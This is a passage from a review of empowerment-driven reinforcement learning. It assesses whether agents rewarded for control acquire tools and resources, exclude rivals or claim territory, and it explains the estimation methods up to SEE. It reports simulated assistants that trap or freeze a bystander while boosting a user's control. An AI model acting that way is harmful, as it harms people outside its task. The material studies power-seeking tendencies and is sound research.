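In the second experiment, a line of lava divided a world of 5 × 6 × 5 cells, and the agent started on the smaller side. An agent next to lava dies, after which its moves have no effect. The agent usually picked up a block of earth from one cell away from the lava, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side. Taking a block from the edge would have let the lava flow into the gap. The bridge was in place within 50 turns.

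The agent had no plan to build a bridge, since it only chose the best next state. Salge and colleagues explain the sequence as a series of local gains, in which holding the block gave the agent more options than not holding it, and placing it at the stream gave more options than keeping it. The selection rule supports this explanation, because the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, so picking up the block must have scored at least as well as the other eleven actions. This is evidence of acquisition in the sense used here, by an agent whose reward counted only places.

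The sampling method may have produced part of the gain. Salge and colleagues approximate the number of outcomes that m random sequences will find as

|S| − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ

where |S| is the true number of reachable outcomes, p(s) is the chance that a single random sequence ends in outcome s, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Rare outcomes tend to go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one random sequence in 10,000 ends in a certain cell across the lava when the agent is empty-handed, and one in 1,000 does so when it already holds a block. A thousand samples would find that cell with a probability of about 10 per cent in the first case and 63 per cent in the second. An exact calculation would count the cell both times. The estimate therefore rewards the agent for making a crossing easy as well as for making it possible, and an agent with a perfect count might have had less reason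 to pick the block up.

Salge and colleagues consider this bias useful, because an outcome that many action sequences lead to is harder to lose. The bias also means that the method of estimating empowerment can make an agent appear more or less interested in an object.

The agent could not carry a hoard, because the design required it to put down or destroy one block before taking another. The experiment therefore covers only the step from no blocks to one, where another block adds the most, as in the earlier example of spending stones. It cannot show how much a second block, or a twentieth, would have added to the agent's empowerment. The agent could have piled up earth as a depot, but that would have raised its count of reachable places only if it helped the agent move around within the next 15 steps.

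### Surviving the lava

The third experiment tested whether agents could survive spreading lava. The world measured 8 × 3 × 7 cells, with earth in the lowest four layers. The agent started in one corner, and a block of lava above the ground in another corner spread every five turns. No agent died in about 50 trials.

The trials began similarly. The agent moved to the middle, where it estimated it could reach roughly 55 to 65 places, and dug and placed blocks without much pattern. From about turn 10, its estimates fell as the lava cut off more ground. What happened next depended on how the agent had already changed the terrain, which differed between trials only because of random sampling.

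Most often the agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stepped onto it. If other blocks stood nearby, it sometimes connected them with small bridges, but in some trials it stayed on an island one block wide. The second most common solution was to dig a hole, close it overhead and dig a network of tunnels, avoiding breaks in the ceiling. In other trials the agent stopped the flow with a dam and a trench, using blocks that it had placed mostly by accident before the lava arrived.

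The agents in caves could reach more places than the agents on islands, so the most common response did not preserve the most control. With a horizon of 15 steps, the agent barely reacted to the lava while it was far away, and had fewer options by the time it did react. An agent with this horizon would also be slow to collect supplies for a distant winter, even with unlimited storage.

Salge and colleagues concede that a designer could have taught an agent to avoid lava with a large penalty for touching it. They see empowerment as more widely useful because the same reward that keeps the agent out of the lava also leads it to dig a cave or build a bridge to another island. Their evidence is mainly pictures and graphs of runs they describe as typical or representative, and the absence of deaths. They rank the three solutions by frequency but give no counts, so it is hard to judge how reliably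 each one appears.

### Keys, bricks and the label "resource gathering"

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent no model of the world. It saw an image of its surroundings, and neural networks estimated its empowerment from experience. The agent had a five-step horizon and received no external reward. In most of the worlds, it chose the action that led to the highest expected empowerment.

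The first results reproduce the older ones. Empowerment was highest in the centre of an open room, at the crossing of a cross-shaped room and near the doors between two rooms. It was low around a fixed box and high around a movable one. With a row of four movable boxes, it was highest around the row. Nobody had to decide separately whether the boxes' positions should count, because the outcome was whatever the final image showed. An item outside the image could add to the agent's empowerment only through its later effects on something in it.

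Three of the worlds contained something to use or pick up. In one, a locked door separated two rooms and the agent could collect a key. Empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze, and the agent survived by walling off the entrance to a corridor. In the third, the agent laid bricks to hold back lava in a straight corridor. In a further simulation, the agent was a rolling sphere that learned to escape another sphere chasing it.

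Ji and colleagues cite Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 paper for the idea that empowerment leads agents to acquire resources, and list "resource gathering" among the behaviours that earlier work had predicted and had shown in simple experiments. The phrase overstates what the 2015 experiments showed. Taking the key counts as acquisition, since it opens a door that would otherwise stay shut. But the world held one key with one use, and the published result shows where empowerment was highest, not how often an agent fetched the key. Mohamed and Rezende describe the agent laying bricks but not collecting them. It used up the bricks to protect itself, which is better classed as altering the environment.

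No agent in these small worlds stockpiled anything. In the key experiment the agent picked up a tool, and in the other two the agents built a barrier. Citing these experiments as evidence of resource acquisition could lead readers to think that small worlds had already settled whether such agents gather resources, and that the only open question was whether the result holds at a larger scale.

### Measuring what a tool can do

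More recent work at the University of Hertfordshire deals with tools directly. *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning* (Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, 2023) introduced object empowerment, which measures an agent's influence over one object instead of over everything it can observe. That study used one tool and one object. Rasheed, Polani and colleagues extended the idea to several tools and objects in *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, after presenting preliminary versions at workshops in 2025.

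For a tool T, an object O and a horizon of h steps, object empowerment in their deterministic worlds is

E(s) = log₂ (number of different states of O that the agent can produce from s in h steps with T)

The tests used MiniHack, a toolkit for building small grid worlds with the rules of the dungeon game NetHack. An agent picks up a tool by walking onto it. Using the tool takes three actions: choosing to apply something, selecting the tool, and picking a direction.

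The first world contained a tree, a wall, an axe, a pickaxe, a tin opener and a key. An agent next to the tree with the axe can chop the tree or leave it, and these two outcomes give it one bit of object empowerment over a horizon of three steps. In cells not next to the tree, it has none. Before the agent has the axe, the only cell with any value is the one where the axe lies, because from there the agent can pick it up, reach the tree and chop it within eight steps. This gives the agent a reason to go to the axe first and then to the tree.

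To compare tools, Rasheed and colleagues averaged object empowerment over all states of the world for each tool and object. In the first world, the axe influenced only the tree and the pickaxe only the wall. The tin opener and the key scored zero throughout, so by this measure they were not tools in that world. The second world contained a boulder and a door, with the following averages in units of 10⁻⁷ bits.

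| Tool | Boulder | Door | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wand | 5.292 | 6.138 | 9.564 |
| Axe | 0 | 3.281 | 3.281 |
| Tin opener | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Katana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are tiny because the value is zero in nearly every state, and only their order matters. The wand ranks first because it can destroy both objects and works from a distance. In two cells, an agent holding the wand could destroy both objects within six steps. It could leave both standing, destroy either one, or destroy both, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits. Where it had time to destroy either object but not both, it had three outcomes, or 1.58 bits.

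In the third world, a boulder sat behind a locked door. Neither the axe nor the key acts on boulders, but both gave the agent influence over this one at horizons of seven steps or more, because either could get the agent through the door. When the agent stands in front of the closed door, each tool gives it one bit of influence over the door. The key keeps that bit after use because it can lock the door again, while the axe destroys the door and leaves the agent with no further influence over it. An agent that wants lasting control over the door therefore has a reason to prefer the key.

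This might look like an agent choosing its equipment for the sake of control, but the agents also had a task. They received a reward of 1 for destroying the tree, for example, and their total reward in each state was

R̂(s) = R(s) + βE(s)

where R is the task reward and β sets the weight of object empowerment. In the first two worlds β was 0.0009. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent standing beside the tree with its axe for ever would collect about 0.09 in total from its one bit per step, less than a tenth of what it would get for chopping the tree down. Chopping also ends its influence over the tree. Object empowerment alone would have taught the agent to fetch the axe, stand next to the tree and leave it standing. The chopping came from the task reward.

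The researchers also used the formula to select the tool before training began, for an object they had already marked as relevant to the task. They set different horizons for agents with and without the tool, and in the second world they chose a horizon of five steps because it made the value peak where the wand lay. Over ten runs in each world, agents with the added term learned faster than agents with the task reward alone. The experiments did not include other bonuses, such as a reward for novelty, and Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might come from extra reward in general. The study is good evidence that empowerment can identify which tools are useful for what, but it only weakly supports the idea that an agent without a task would acquire tools.

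### From one object to many

The small worlds show that a reward for control can lead an agent to pick up an object. The best evidence is the bridge over the lava, where the agent had no task and its reward did not count possessions. The reward can also lead an agent to destroy the same material when its body has no use for it. The table shows how little else agents could do in these worlds.

| Experiment | Most the agent could hold | Outcomes counted | Steps ahead |
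|---|---|---|---|
| Box on a grid, Klyubin and colleagues | Nothing | Positions of agent and box | 5 |
| Pole on a cart, Klyubin and colleagues | Nothing | Angle of the pole | 10 |
| Block world, Salge and colleagues | One block | Agent's location | 15 |
| Key and door, Mohamed and Rezende | One key | The final image | 5 |
| Tools in MiniHack, Rasheed and colleagues | One of each tool | State of the chosen objects | 3 to 8 |

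Even with a bigger inventory, the block worlds would have been too small to reveal much about accumulation. The 3 × 3 × 8 world has 72 cells, so an agent that counts only its location can have at most log₂ 72, or 6.17, bits of empowerment. The largest of the three worlds allows 7.39 bits. When the climbing agent settled at the top of its staircase after 700 turns, it may have stopped because further building was not worth the effort, as the theory predicts for a stock of resources, or it may equally have run out of room. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing whether the agent stops when it could still gain control by continuing.

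Agents might gather more or less in a larger world. Recipes and a need for food would give them more reason to gather, but they would also have to learn what their materials are for. The 2014 agents already knew exactly what they could do with each block.

Ji and colleagues argue that we should expect rich behaviour only in large, challenging environments, where surviving and collecting resources become difficult. The older experiments are consistent with this but do not test it, because no agent in them could acquire a second unit of something it already held.

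## Do they compete with other agents for resources or territory?

Nearly all the agents described so far were alone in their worlds. When two agents share a world, each can reduce the other's empowerment by acting unpredictably or by using up something they both need. Depending on how an agent expects its rival to behave, maximising empowerment can favour keeping away, shutting the rival out, taking resources first or cooperating. Agents in small simulations have shown some of these responses, but there is almost no evidence on whether empowerment-driven agents hold territory.

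### What a second agent changes

Suppose a stairway light has a switch at each end and is on when the two switches are in different positions. An agent at the bottom has one bit of control over the light if it knows what the person at the top will do. If that person flips the upper switch at random with probability one half, the agent has no control, because the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does. If the probability is one in ten, the agent has 0.53 bits. The other person's unpredictable behaviour raises H(S′ | A), the uncertainty that remains once the agent has acted. A rival that behaves predictably adds no such uncertainty, however active it is. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, analyses an abstract form of this two-switch arrangement.

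A rival can also use up resources. If a rival takes six of the twelve identical blocks of stone in the earlier example, the agent's empowerment falls from 3.70 bits to 2.81. If the agent has more blocks than it could use within its horizon, the rival can take the surplus without lowering the agent's empowerment.

Because empowerment is a logarithm, splitting a pile of identical blocks equally with one rival never reduces an agent's empowerment by more than one bit, however large the pile. The agent therefore has little reason to fight over bulk materials, but more reason to fight over a variety of objects. With twelve different objects, each of which it can use or keep, it has 12 bits of empowerment, and it loses 6 bits if a rival takes six of the objects.

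### Avoid, exclude, take first or cooperate

Keeping away from a rival makes sense when it gets in the way and there is equally good space elsewhere. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line where each could step left, step right or stay put, but could not enter the other's cell. When the agents acted independently, their combined control was 2.5 bits if they stood side by side, 2.92 bits with one empty cell between them and 3.17 bits with two. Coordinating their moves while side by side would have raised their combined control only to 2.58 bits, so they had much more to gain by moving apart. Without the option of staying put, their combined control was 2 bits at every distance, so they had no reason to separate.

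An agent has reason to exclude a rival that might otherwise exclude it. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) describes two agents outside a bathroom with room for one. While the bathroom is empty, each agent has one bit of empowerment because it can go in or stay out. If one goes in, it still has one bit because it can stay or leave, but the other has zero. Going in doesn't increase an agent's empowerment, but it prevents the loss the agent would suffer if the rival went in first.

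The value of this protection depends on how likely the rival is to enter the room. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival has a 10 per cent chance of entering at each step and, once inside, never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that waits outside can expect a total of about 9 bits, while an agent that goes in and stays collects 100. If the rival never enters, the agent collects 100 bits either way and has no reason to occupy the room.

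An agent has a reason to take resources before a rival does if they are scarce, it can store them, and it expects the rival to use them up. If nobody else wants them, twelve stones within easy reach are almost as useful on the ground as in the agent's pack. But if a rival collects one stone per step, an agent that collects at the same rate ends up with six, while one that waits until the rival has finished ends up with none.

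An agent benefits from cooperation when another agent can open up options that would otherwise be out of reach. In one of Capdepuy's simulations, two agents climb a mountain, and an agent at the top has the most choices because it can descend to any level. An agent has a 10 per cent chance of climbing a level alone and a 70 per cent chance with help from an agent just above it. When Capdepuy optimised both agents for their combined empowerment, they usually reached 1.55 bits each. When he improved each agent's policy in turn for its own empowerment, the search cycled between worse solutions, such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits each. He suggests that the agents, which looked only one step ahead, could not account for the later benefits of helping.

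Selfish agents can also leave each other worse off. Capdepuy built a world with two states, and in each state a different agent has most of the control over what happens next. Each agent tries to keep the world in the state that favors it. In the only stable outcome he found, each agent has about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although other pairs of policies would give both about 0.15 bits.

### Three agents and one food supply

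*Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) reports the most direct early experiment on competition for a resource. Three identical agents share a food supply that holds at most 12 units. Each agent is satisfied, hungry or dead, and all three start hungry. They take turns, and on each turn an agent either eats, which uses two units, or does nothing. A hungry agent becomes satisfied if it eats and dies if it doesn't. A satisfied agent that skips a meal becomes hungry, so an agent can survive by eating every second round.

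Guckelsberger and Polani varied how quickly the food grew back, so that the supply over eight rounds was 48, 36 or 12 units. The largest supply was exactly enough for all three agents to eat every round. Each agent chose the action with the highest expected empowerment, looking up to ten rounds ahead. It knew the rules of the world but had to make assumptions about its peers. In some runs, it began by assuming that they were greedy and would eat at every opportunity. In others, it began by assuming that they were sparing and had a 50 per cent chance of eating each time. The agents slowly revised these assumptions when events contradicted them.

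| Food over eight rounds | Agent expects greedy peers | Agent expects sparing peers |
|---|---|---|
| 48 units | Eats constantly if it looks more than one round ahead | Mostly eats, but is indifferent when the supply is high |
| 36 units | Favours keeping the supply high | Eats when the supply is high, holds back when it is low |
| 12 units | Often finds that it has no control, and may starve by choosing at random | Eats only as often as necessary if it looks more than three rounds ahead |

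The agents ate greedily when food was plentiful and held back when it was scarce, rather than racing for the last units. Even an agent that expected greedy peers preferred a full supply once food became slightly scarce, because its peers would never let a depleted supply recover.

The agents' greed in times of plenty came partly from the choice of outcome variables, which included both an agent's own condition and the amount of food left. When the supply regrew quickly, an agent that skipped meals let it fill up and could no longer bring it down to the lower levels. The agent therefore had more control over the supply when less food was left. If the outcomes had included only whether the agent was satisfied, hungry or dead, it would not have had this reason to eat.

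Guckelsberger and Polani then ran 21,600 simulations to compare survival. After eight rounds, the agents' initial assumption about their peers made little difference. But after four rounds, when food was very scarce, agents that had assumed their peers would eat sparingly survived much more often. With a supply of 12 units, all three agents were still alive after four rounds, even when they looked only one round ahead. Agents that expected greedy peers sometimes concluded that they would die whatever they did, so they had no reason to prefer eating to starving.

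These results suggest that empowerment doesn't automatically make agents fight over food, but the agents had few ways to fight in this world. They couldn't store food, block access to it or attack one another, and a meal protected an agent for only one extra round. So the experiment could not show agents taking food first to keep it, or excluding their rivals.

### Dominance and crowding

In later work, agents affect each other physically. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and only that pendulum's angle counted as an outcome for that agent. The calculation treated the other agent's possible actions as noise and looked for an equilibrium in which neither agent could gain by changing its own distribution of actions.

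When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its pendulum upright while the tendon restrained the weaker agent's. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could end up upright, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than one that dominated a weak partner. Neither agent received a reward for dominating the other. If one agent instead maximised its partner's empowerment, the partner could get its pendulum upright in many cases where it would have failed alone.

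Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to line up with their neighbours. Without empowerment, the whole flock soon flew in one direction, and its members lost control over their own headings. When each agent sought control over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The agents resisted aligning with the group, but they did not claim any particular space.

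Other agents can also increase an agent's empowerment. In a simulation by Capdepuy, 1,000 agents moved around a 100 × 100 grid and could sense only how many others were nearby and in which directions. Neighbours served as landmarks that let an agent tell the results of its moves apart. Agents that selfishly sought empowerment formed clusters, evenly spaced patterns and other structures. They averaged 0.53 to 0.60 bits of empowerment each, compared with 0.40 for agents moving at random and 1.38 for agents following a rule optimised for the whole group. According to Capdepuy, the selfish agents did worse than those following the group rule because they sometimes crowded their neighbours, leaving them barely able to move.

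### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent can also reduce someone's control without seeking any for itself. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander on 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals. The researchers trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps and left the bystander out of its reward. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

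The experiments tested four kinds of assistant, each in 100 randomly generated layouts. For comparison, they also included assistants trained to help the user reach a goal inferred from the user's behaviour. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
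| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal until the end of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. An assistant that could move boxes from a distance left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing it would not have helped the user. In the last condition, assistants sometimes froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user.

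Helping the user gain control could reduce the bystander's control because the assistant, user and bystander shared a small space, and the bystander could not use a position that the assistant blocked. The assistant did not value its own control, so a desire for power cannot explain the bystander's losses. The losses were not inevitable either. Under the empowerment reward, assistants that could move any box did less harm than those that could move only adjacent boxes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the less restricted assistants had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

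The low figure for freezing may depend on how the researchers estimated empowerment. By the noise argument, an assistant should gain by freezing a bystander who might get in the user's way. But the estimate always assumed that the bystander would move at random, which Yang and colleagues think removed much of the incentive to freeze them. The estimate also measured only how much a person's first move revealed about their position three steps later, with everyone moving at random in between. The percentages count any reduction in that measure, however small, so they show how often the bystander lost control but not how much.

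Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, in a separate set of 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

### Almost no evidence on territory

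None of these experiments shows an empowerment-driven agent claiming an area and keeping rivals out, let alone expanding that area. The bathroom example comes closest, but Capdepuy worked it out on paper, and other agents are kept out only by the rule that one agent fits inside. The stronger pendulum holds a position to its partner's disadvantage, but that position isn't land or a resource. The houses that Ji and colleagues report in Crafter don't show territorial behavior either, because the game has no rival players to keep out.

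There are theoretical reasons to expect some territorial behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that competition will force an agent either to defend a place where it has a lot of control or to keep finding new ones. It adds that an agent's empowerment can stay high if the others behave regularly or submissively. An agent might therefore tolerate such neighbours and drive out erratic ones, but no experiment supports the prediction.

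Hostile or seemingly territorial behaviour in other studies has different causes. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes a game character that tries to raise its own empowerment and lower the player's, so its designers built the hostility into the objective. In *Neural MMO* (2019), a game for large numbers of learning agents, competing populations settled in different parts of the map to avoid competition, and empowerment was not their reward.

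Environments suitable for a test already exist. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a game in which five players claim walls by painting them in their own colours, and one of its computer-controlled players frequently invades its neighbours' territory. The game rewards players for the walls they claim, so it shows only that agents will take territory when a designer rewards them for it. Replacing that reward with empowerment, measured over something other than the walls, would test whether they also take territory for the sake of control.

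## Why did the evidence stay small, and how was the obstacle overcome?

Researchers kept to small worlds mainly because empowerment is hard to compute. An empowerment reward requires the program to work out everything the agent could bring about from its present state, and to repeat this for every state the agent might visit, whereas a reward for finding a diamond only requires it to detect the diamond. From 2015, researchers replaced the exact calculation with neural networks, but these still worked on little more than grids, pendulums and simple robots. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues extended the work to larger worlds by using ideas from skill learning, which trains agents to behave in many distinguishable ways.

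### Why exact calculation fails

The standard exact method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from communication theory. It starts by treating all action sequences as equally likely. It then calculates how often each outcome would occur, raises the probability of sequences with distinctive outcomes, and repeats these two steps until the probabilities settle.

Mohamed and Rezende show that one correction is enough in a deterministic world. The algorithm gives each sequence a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of sequences with the same result, and empowerment is the logarithm of the total weight. In the corner of a grid, two of the four moves leave the agent where it is, so those two get a weight of ½ each and the other two get 1 each. The total is 3, so empowerment is the familiar log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

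The calculation is slow because every pass covers every action sequence. In the block world of Salge and colleagues, there are 12¹⁵ sequences, and a computer checking a million per second would need almost 500 years to assess one state. Crafter has 17 actions, so a horizon of 100 steps would give about 10¹²³ sequences.

The amount of computation also grows with the number of states. Mohamed and Rezende give the algorithm's complexity as roughly NᴷS², where N is the number of actions, K the number of steps and S the number of states. An agent alone on a 20 × 20 grid has 400 possible states. If each cell can also be full or empty, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of the cells, or about 10¹²⁰. Adding the objects that make a world interesting for a study of resources therefore makes the exact method infeasible.

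Salge and colleagues avoided the full count by sampling random action sequences. This relies on a deterministic world, where an agent that reaches a place once can reach it again by repeating the same actions. In a world with wandering zombies, the agent may have arrived by luck. Sampling also requires a model of the world to try the sequences in, but a Crafter player sees only a small part of the map.

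An agent that seeks empowerment has to compare states, so even a quick estimate for one state would not be enough. The agent in the block world compared only the twelve states it could reach with its next action. To plan a longer path towards a high-empowerment state, an agent needs estimates for many states it has not yet visited.

### Estimating empowerment with neural networks

Mohamed and Rezende turned the calculation around. Instead of listing the results of every action sequence, they trained a network, called a decoder, to infer the actions from the states before and after them. If the decoder can reliably identify the actions, they must have had distinguishable results. With q as the probability that the decoder assigns to the actions actually taken, they used the inequality

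I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(A | s, S′)]

where E is the average over many attempts. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, an estimate that decoder errors can only reduce. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between four moves that lead to four different cells. The true value is 2 bits. A decoder that assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the correct move gives 2 + log₂ 0.7, or about 1.49 bits.

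The program could calculate this bound from the agent's experience, without a model of the world or a list of its states. Another network proposed action sequences, and a third learned to output an empowerment estimate directly from an image. The computation required now grew in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. In a small world with two rooms, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the exact values.

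The method's weakness is that its networks depend on each other. The decoder learns from sequences supplied by the proposing network, which favours sequences the decoder can already identify. When Ji and colleagues later ran the method on larger problems, the proposals became unstable and spoiled the data for further training.

In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) kept the decoder but added a differentiable model of the world. This let the program calculate how a small change in an action would alter the result, and so train the decoder and the proposing network together. In most of their experiments, they also simplified the horizon by measuring how much one action influenced the next state, and trained the agent to maximise the sum of these values over time.

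Their agents swung up a pendulum, kept a ball away from the walls of a box and balanced a two-legged robot. In another test, four balls shared a box, each measuring its surroundings with 40 simulated laser beams. The balls moved closer together because the measurements changed more when another ball was near, but they tended to avoid collisions. For the robot and the balls, the program learned its model of the world from data.

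Karl and colleagues compared their sums of one-step empowerment with empowerment over five steps for the pendulum and ten steps for the single ball, and found similar behaviour. But the two measures can disagree elsewhere. In a doorway one cell wide, an agent with four moves has three possible results after one step, or 1.58 bits, compared with 2 bits on open floor. An agent that adds up one-step values would therefore leave the doorway, even though a doorway between two rooms can be the best place to stand over a longer horizon. For the same reason, an ingredient in a long recipe would count only through the one-step control it eventually brings. The method is also limited because it needs a differentiable model, and a recipe that either works or fails does not respond to small changes.

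Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, argued that variational bounds were often biased and unstable and needed too much data. They looked instead for a kind of channel whose capacity has a known formula. In a linear Gaussian channel, the outcome O depends on the actions A through

O = G(s)A + noise

where the matrix G(s) describes how strongly each action affects each feature of the outcome from state s. The empowerment is then

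E(s) = max over p₁, p₂, … of ½ Σ log(1 + σᵢpᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P

Each singular value σᵢ of G(s) measures how strongly the agent can push the outcome in one independent direction. P limits the total strength of the actions, and the formula divides that total optimally among the directions.

Few real systems are linear, so Zhao and colleagues trained networks to translate observations and action sequences into codes with an approximately linear relationship. Their method, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment (LatentGCE), found the centre of a box, as did the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues, but only LatentGCE consistently balanced a pendulum. It also balanced the pendulum from images alone, and kept a one-legged hopping robot upright with a horizon of 64 steps.

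The formula gives the exact capacity of the learned channel, which may differ from the real one. Ji and colleagues point out that to learn the channel well, the program must already have tried many action sequences in highly empowered regions. For example, an agent that has rarely been near a ball has little data on how it could kick one. The data required grows with the number of joints and objects.

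LatentGCE and the 2015 method also measure control by action sequences fixed in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two levers opens a red door and which opens a blue one. An agent that must choose a lever before seeing the result has no control over which door opens, but an agent that can see the result first has one bit of control. In a game with moving enemies, fixed sequences would miss much of what a competent player can do.

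### Skills without a choice of starting point

Skill learning avoids the search through action sequences. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) proposed that an agent without a task should maximise the mutual information between its options (courses of action much like skills) and the states in which they end. In the methods that followed, the program draws a random skill vector, runs the corresponding policy and trains a classifier to identify the vector from the agent's movements. The agent earns more reward when the classifier succeeds, so it learns skills that have different results. Each skill is a policy, so it can react to events.

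These methods worked on much larger problems than the empowerment estimators did. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) developed a version called contrastive successor features and tested it on six control tasks, including one with a simulated humanoid. They measured how many different positions the agent reached. On most tasks it did about as well as METRA, one of the strongest earlier skill learners.

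Skill learning is easier partly because every skill usually starts from the same or nearly the same state. The program only has to increase the agent's control from that state, which is its effective empowerment. It doesn't have to estimate whether the agent would have more control somewhere else, and the reward gives the agent no reason to move to a better place before a skill begins. In the mountain example, a skill learner that starts in the car park would learn many different walks from there, but would have no reason to treat the peak as a better starting point.

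By 2024, researchers could train agents to use control in large continuous worlds, but not to seek it. Ji and colleagues write in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that they know of no earlier work that maximised potential empowerment at scale in such worlds. Zheng and colleagues also left open whether their method would work in Craftax, which has more objects, includes random events and shows only part of the map.

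### How SEE works

Ji and colleagues connected the two fields by using skills to estimate empowerment. If an agent's skills lead to many distinguishable futures from a state, the state's potential empowerment is at least as large as the control those skills exert. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains a set of skills to measure this control and a second policy to seek states where it is high.

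Each skill vector z is a random point on a sphere of radius 1. A network φ turns every state into a vector of the same length, and the classifier gives each skill a raw score:

f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / τ

Here s₀ is the state where the skill began, s₊ is a later state and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The score is high if the agent has moved in the direction of z in the coordinates φ has learned. Contrastive successor features compares each state with the next one, whereas SEE compares states separated by a random delay, so its classifier can detect slower effects. The delay averages about 100 steps in the continuous tests.

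To train the classifier, the program shows it a starting state, a later state, the skill that actually ran and a batch of other skills. The loss for each example, known as InfoNCE, is

L = log Σⱼ exp f(s₀, s₊, zⱼ) − f(s₀, s₊, z)

where z is the true skill and the sum covers the whole batch, including z. The loss falls as the true skill's score rises above the others. In a well-trained classifier, the raw score minus a normalising term equals the logarithm of how much more likely the skill has become, given the outcome. For example, if the outcome makes the true skill eight times as likely as it was beforehand, the normalised score is 3 bits.

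The value of a skill is the average of this score over its future steps, with earlier steps counting more. Averaging over all skills gives

average skill value ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

The first gap comes from the classifier's mistakes, and the second from the possibility that a better set of skills exists. A low estimate can therefore mean that the state offers little control or that the agent has not yet learned what to do there.

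SEE repeats the following steps:

1. Run the seeking policy for 100 steps and record the state it reaches.
2. Draw a random skill and run it from that state for the rest of the episode, which is another 300 steps in the continuous tests.
3. Train the classifier on recent skill runs.
4. Adjust the skills to increase the classifier's score.
5. For each state in the training data, draw eight random skills and average their predicted values.
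6. Adjust the seeking policy to maximise the discounted sum of these averages.

The program doesn't have to run all eight skills from each state, because a network is trained to predict their values. It also doesn't need an estimate for every possible state. The seeking policy takes the agent to new starting points, the agent practices the skills there, and the results improve the estimates along its path. Ji and colleagues call this a two-stage rollout.

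To test whether the switch between policies mattered, they trained the two policies in separate episodes, so that the skills always began at the usual starting point. The agent still learned meaningful skills from there, but its seeking policy ended far from the centre of the arena in one test and far from the blocks in another. The modified algorithm had the same classifier and the same reward for seeking, so this result supports their explanation of what skill learning had been missing. One drawback of the combined training is that a useful state can look poor until the agent has practised there, so the agent may never learn how useful the state is if its seeking policy leaves too early.

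The proof that training improves the lower bound assumes a perfect classifier and exact policy updates from a fixed starting state. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not hold in practice. In the continuous tests, they also departed from the definition of empowerment by adding training pairs from the middle of a run, because a classifier trained only on pairs that began at a skill's true starting state overfitted to those states. A state halfway through a skill may already reveal which skill is running, so the score can include information that the start alone would not provide. They also relabelled old runs with other starting states and skills to get more training from the same data, but they report that this introduced bias and made some skills collapse.

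### A reward that becomes a bound during training

The normalising term is needed to measure empowerment, but it discourages exploration. When Zheng and colleagues included it in the reward for a simulated four-legged robot, their method failed to discover skills, so they left it out and rewarded the raw score. SEE cannot leave it out permanently, because the raw score does not measure information in bits.

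Ji and colleagues instead introduce the term gradually. The reward for a skill is

r = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ log(average of exp f over 1,024 skills)

where s′ is the next state, and the average includes the skill being run and 1,023 random ones. The weight λ is 0 for the first 30 per cent of training, rises steadily to 1 over the next 50 per cent and stays there for the final 20 per cent.

A simplified case with two skills, z = +1 and z = −1, shows what the term does. If running the first skill moves the agent far enough to give raw scores of +2 for that skill and −2 for the other, the normalised score for the first skill is 0.97 bits. If the agent moves ten times as far, the raw scores become +20 and −20, but the normalised score rises only to 1 bit, the most that a choice between two equally likely skills can convey.

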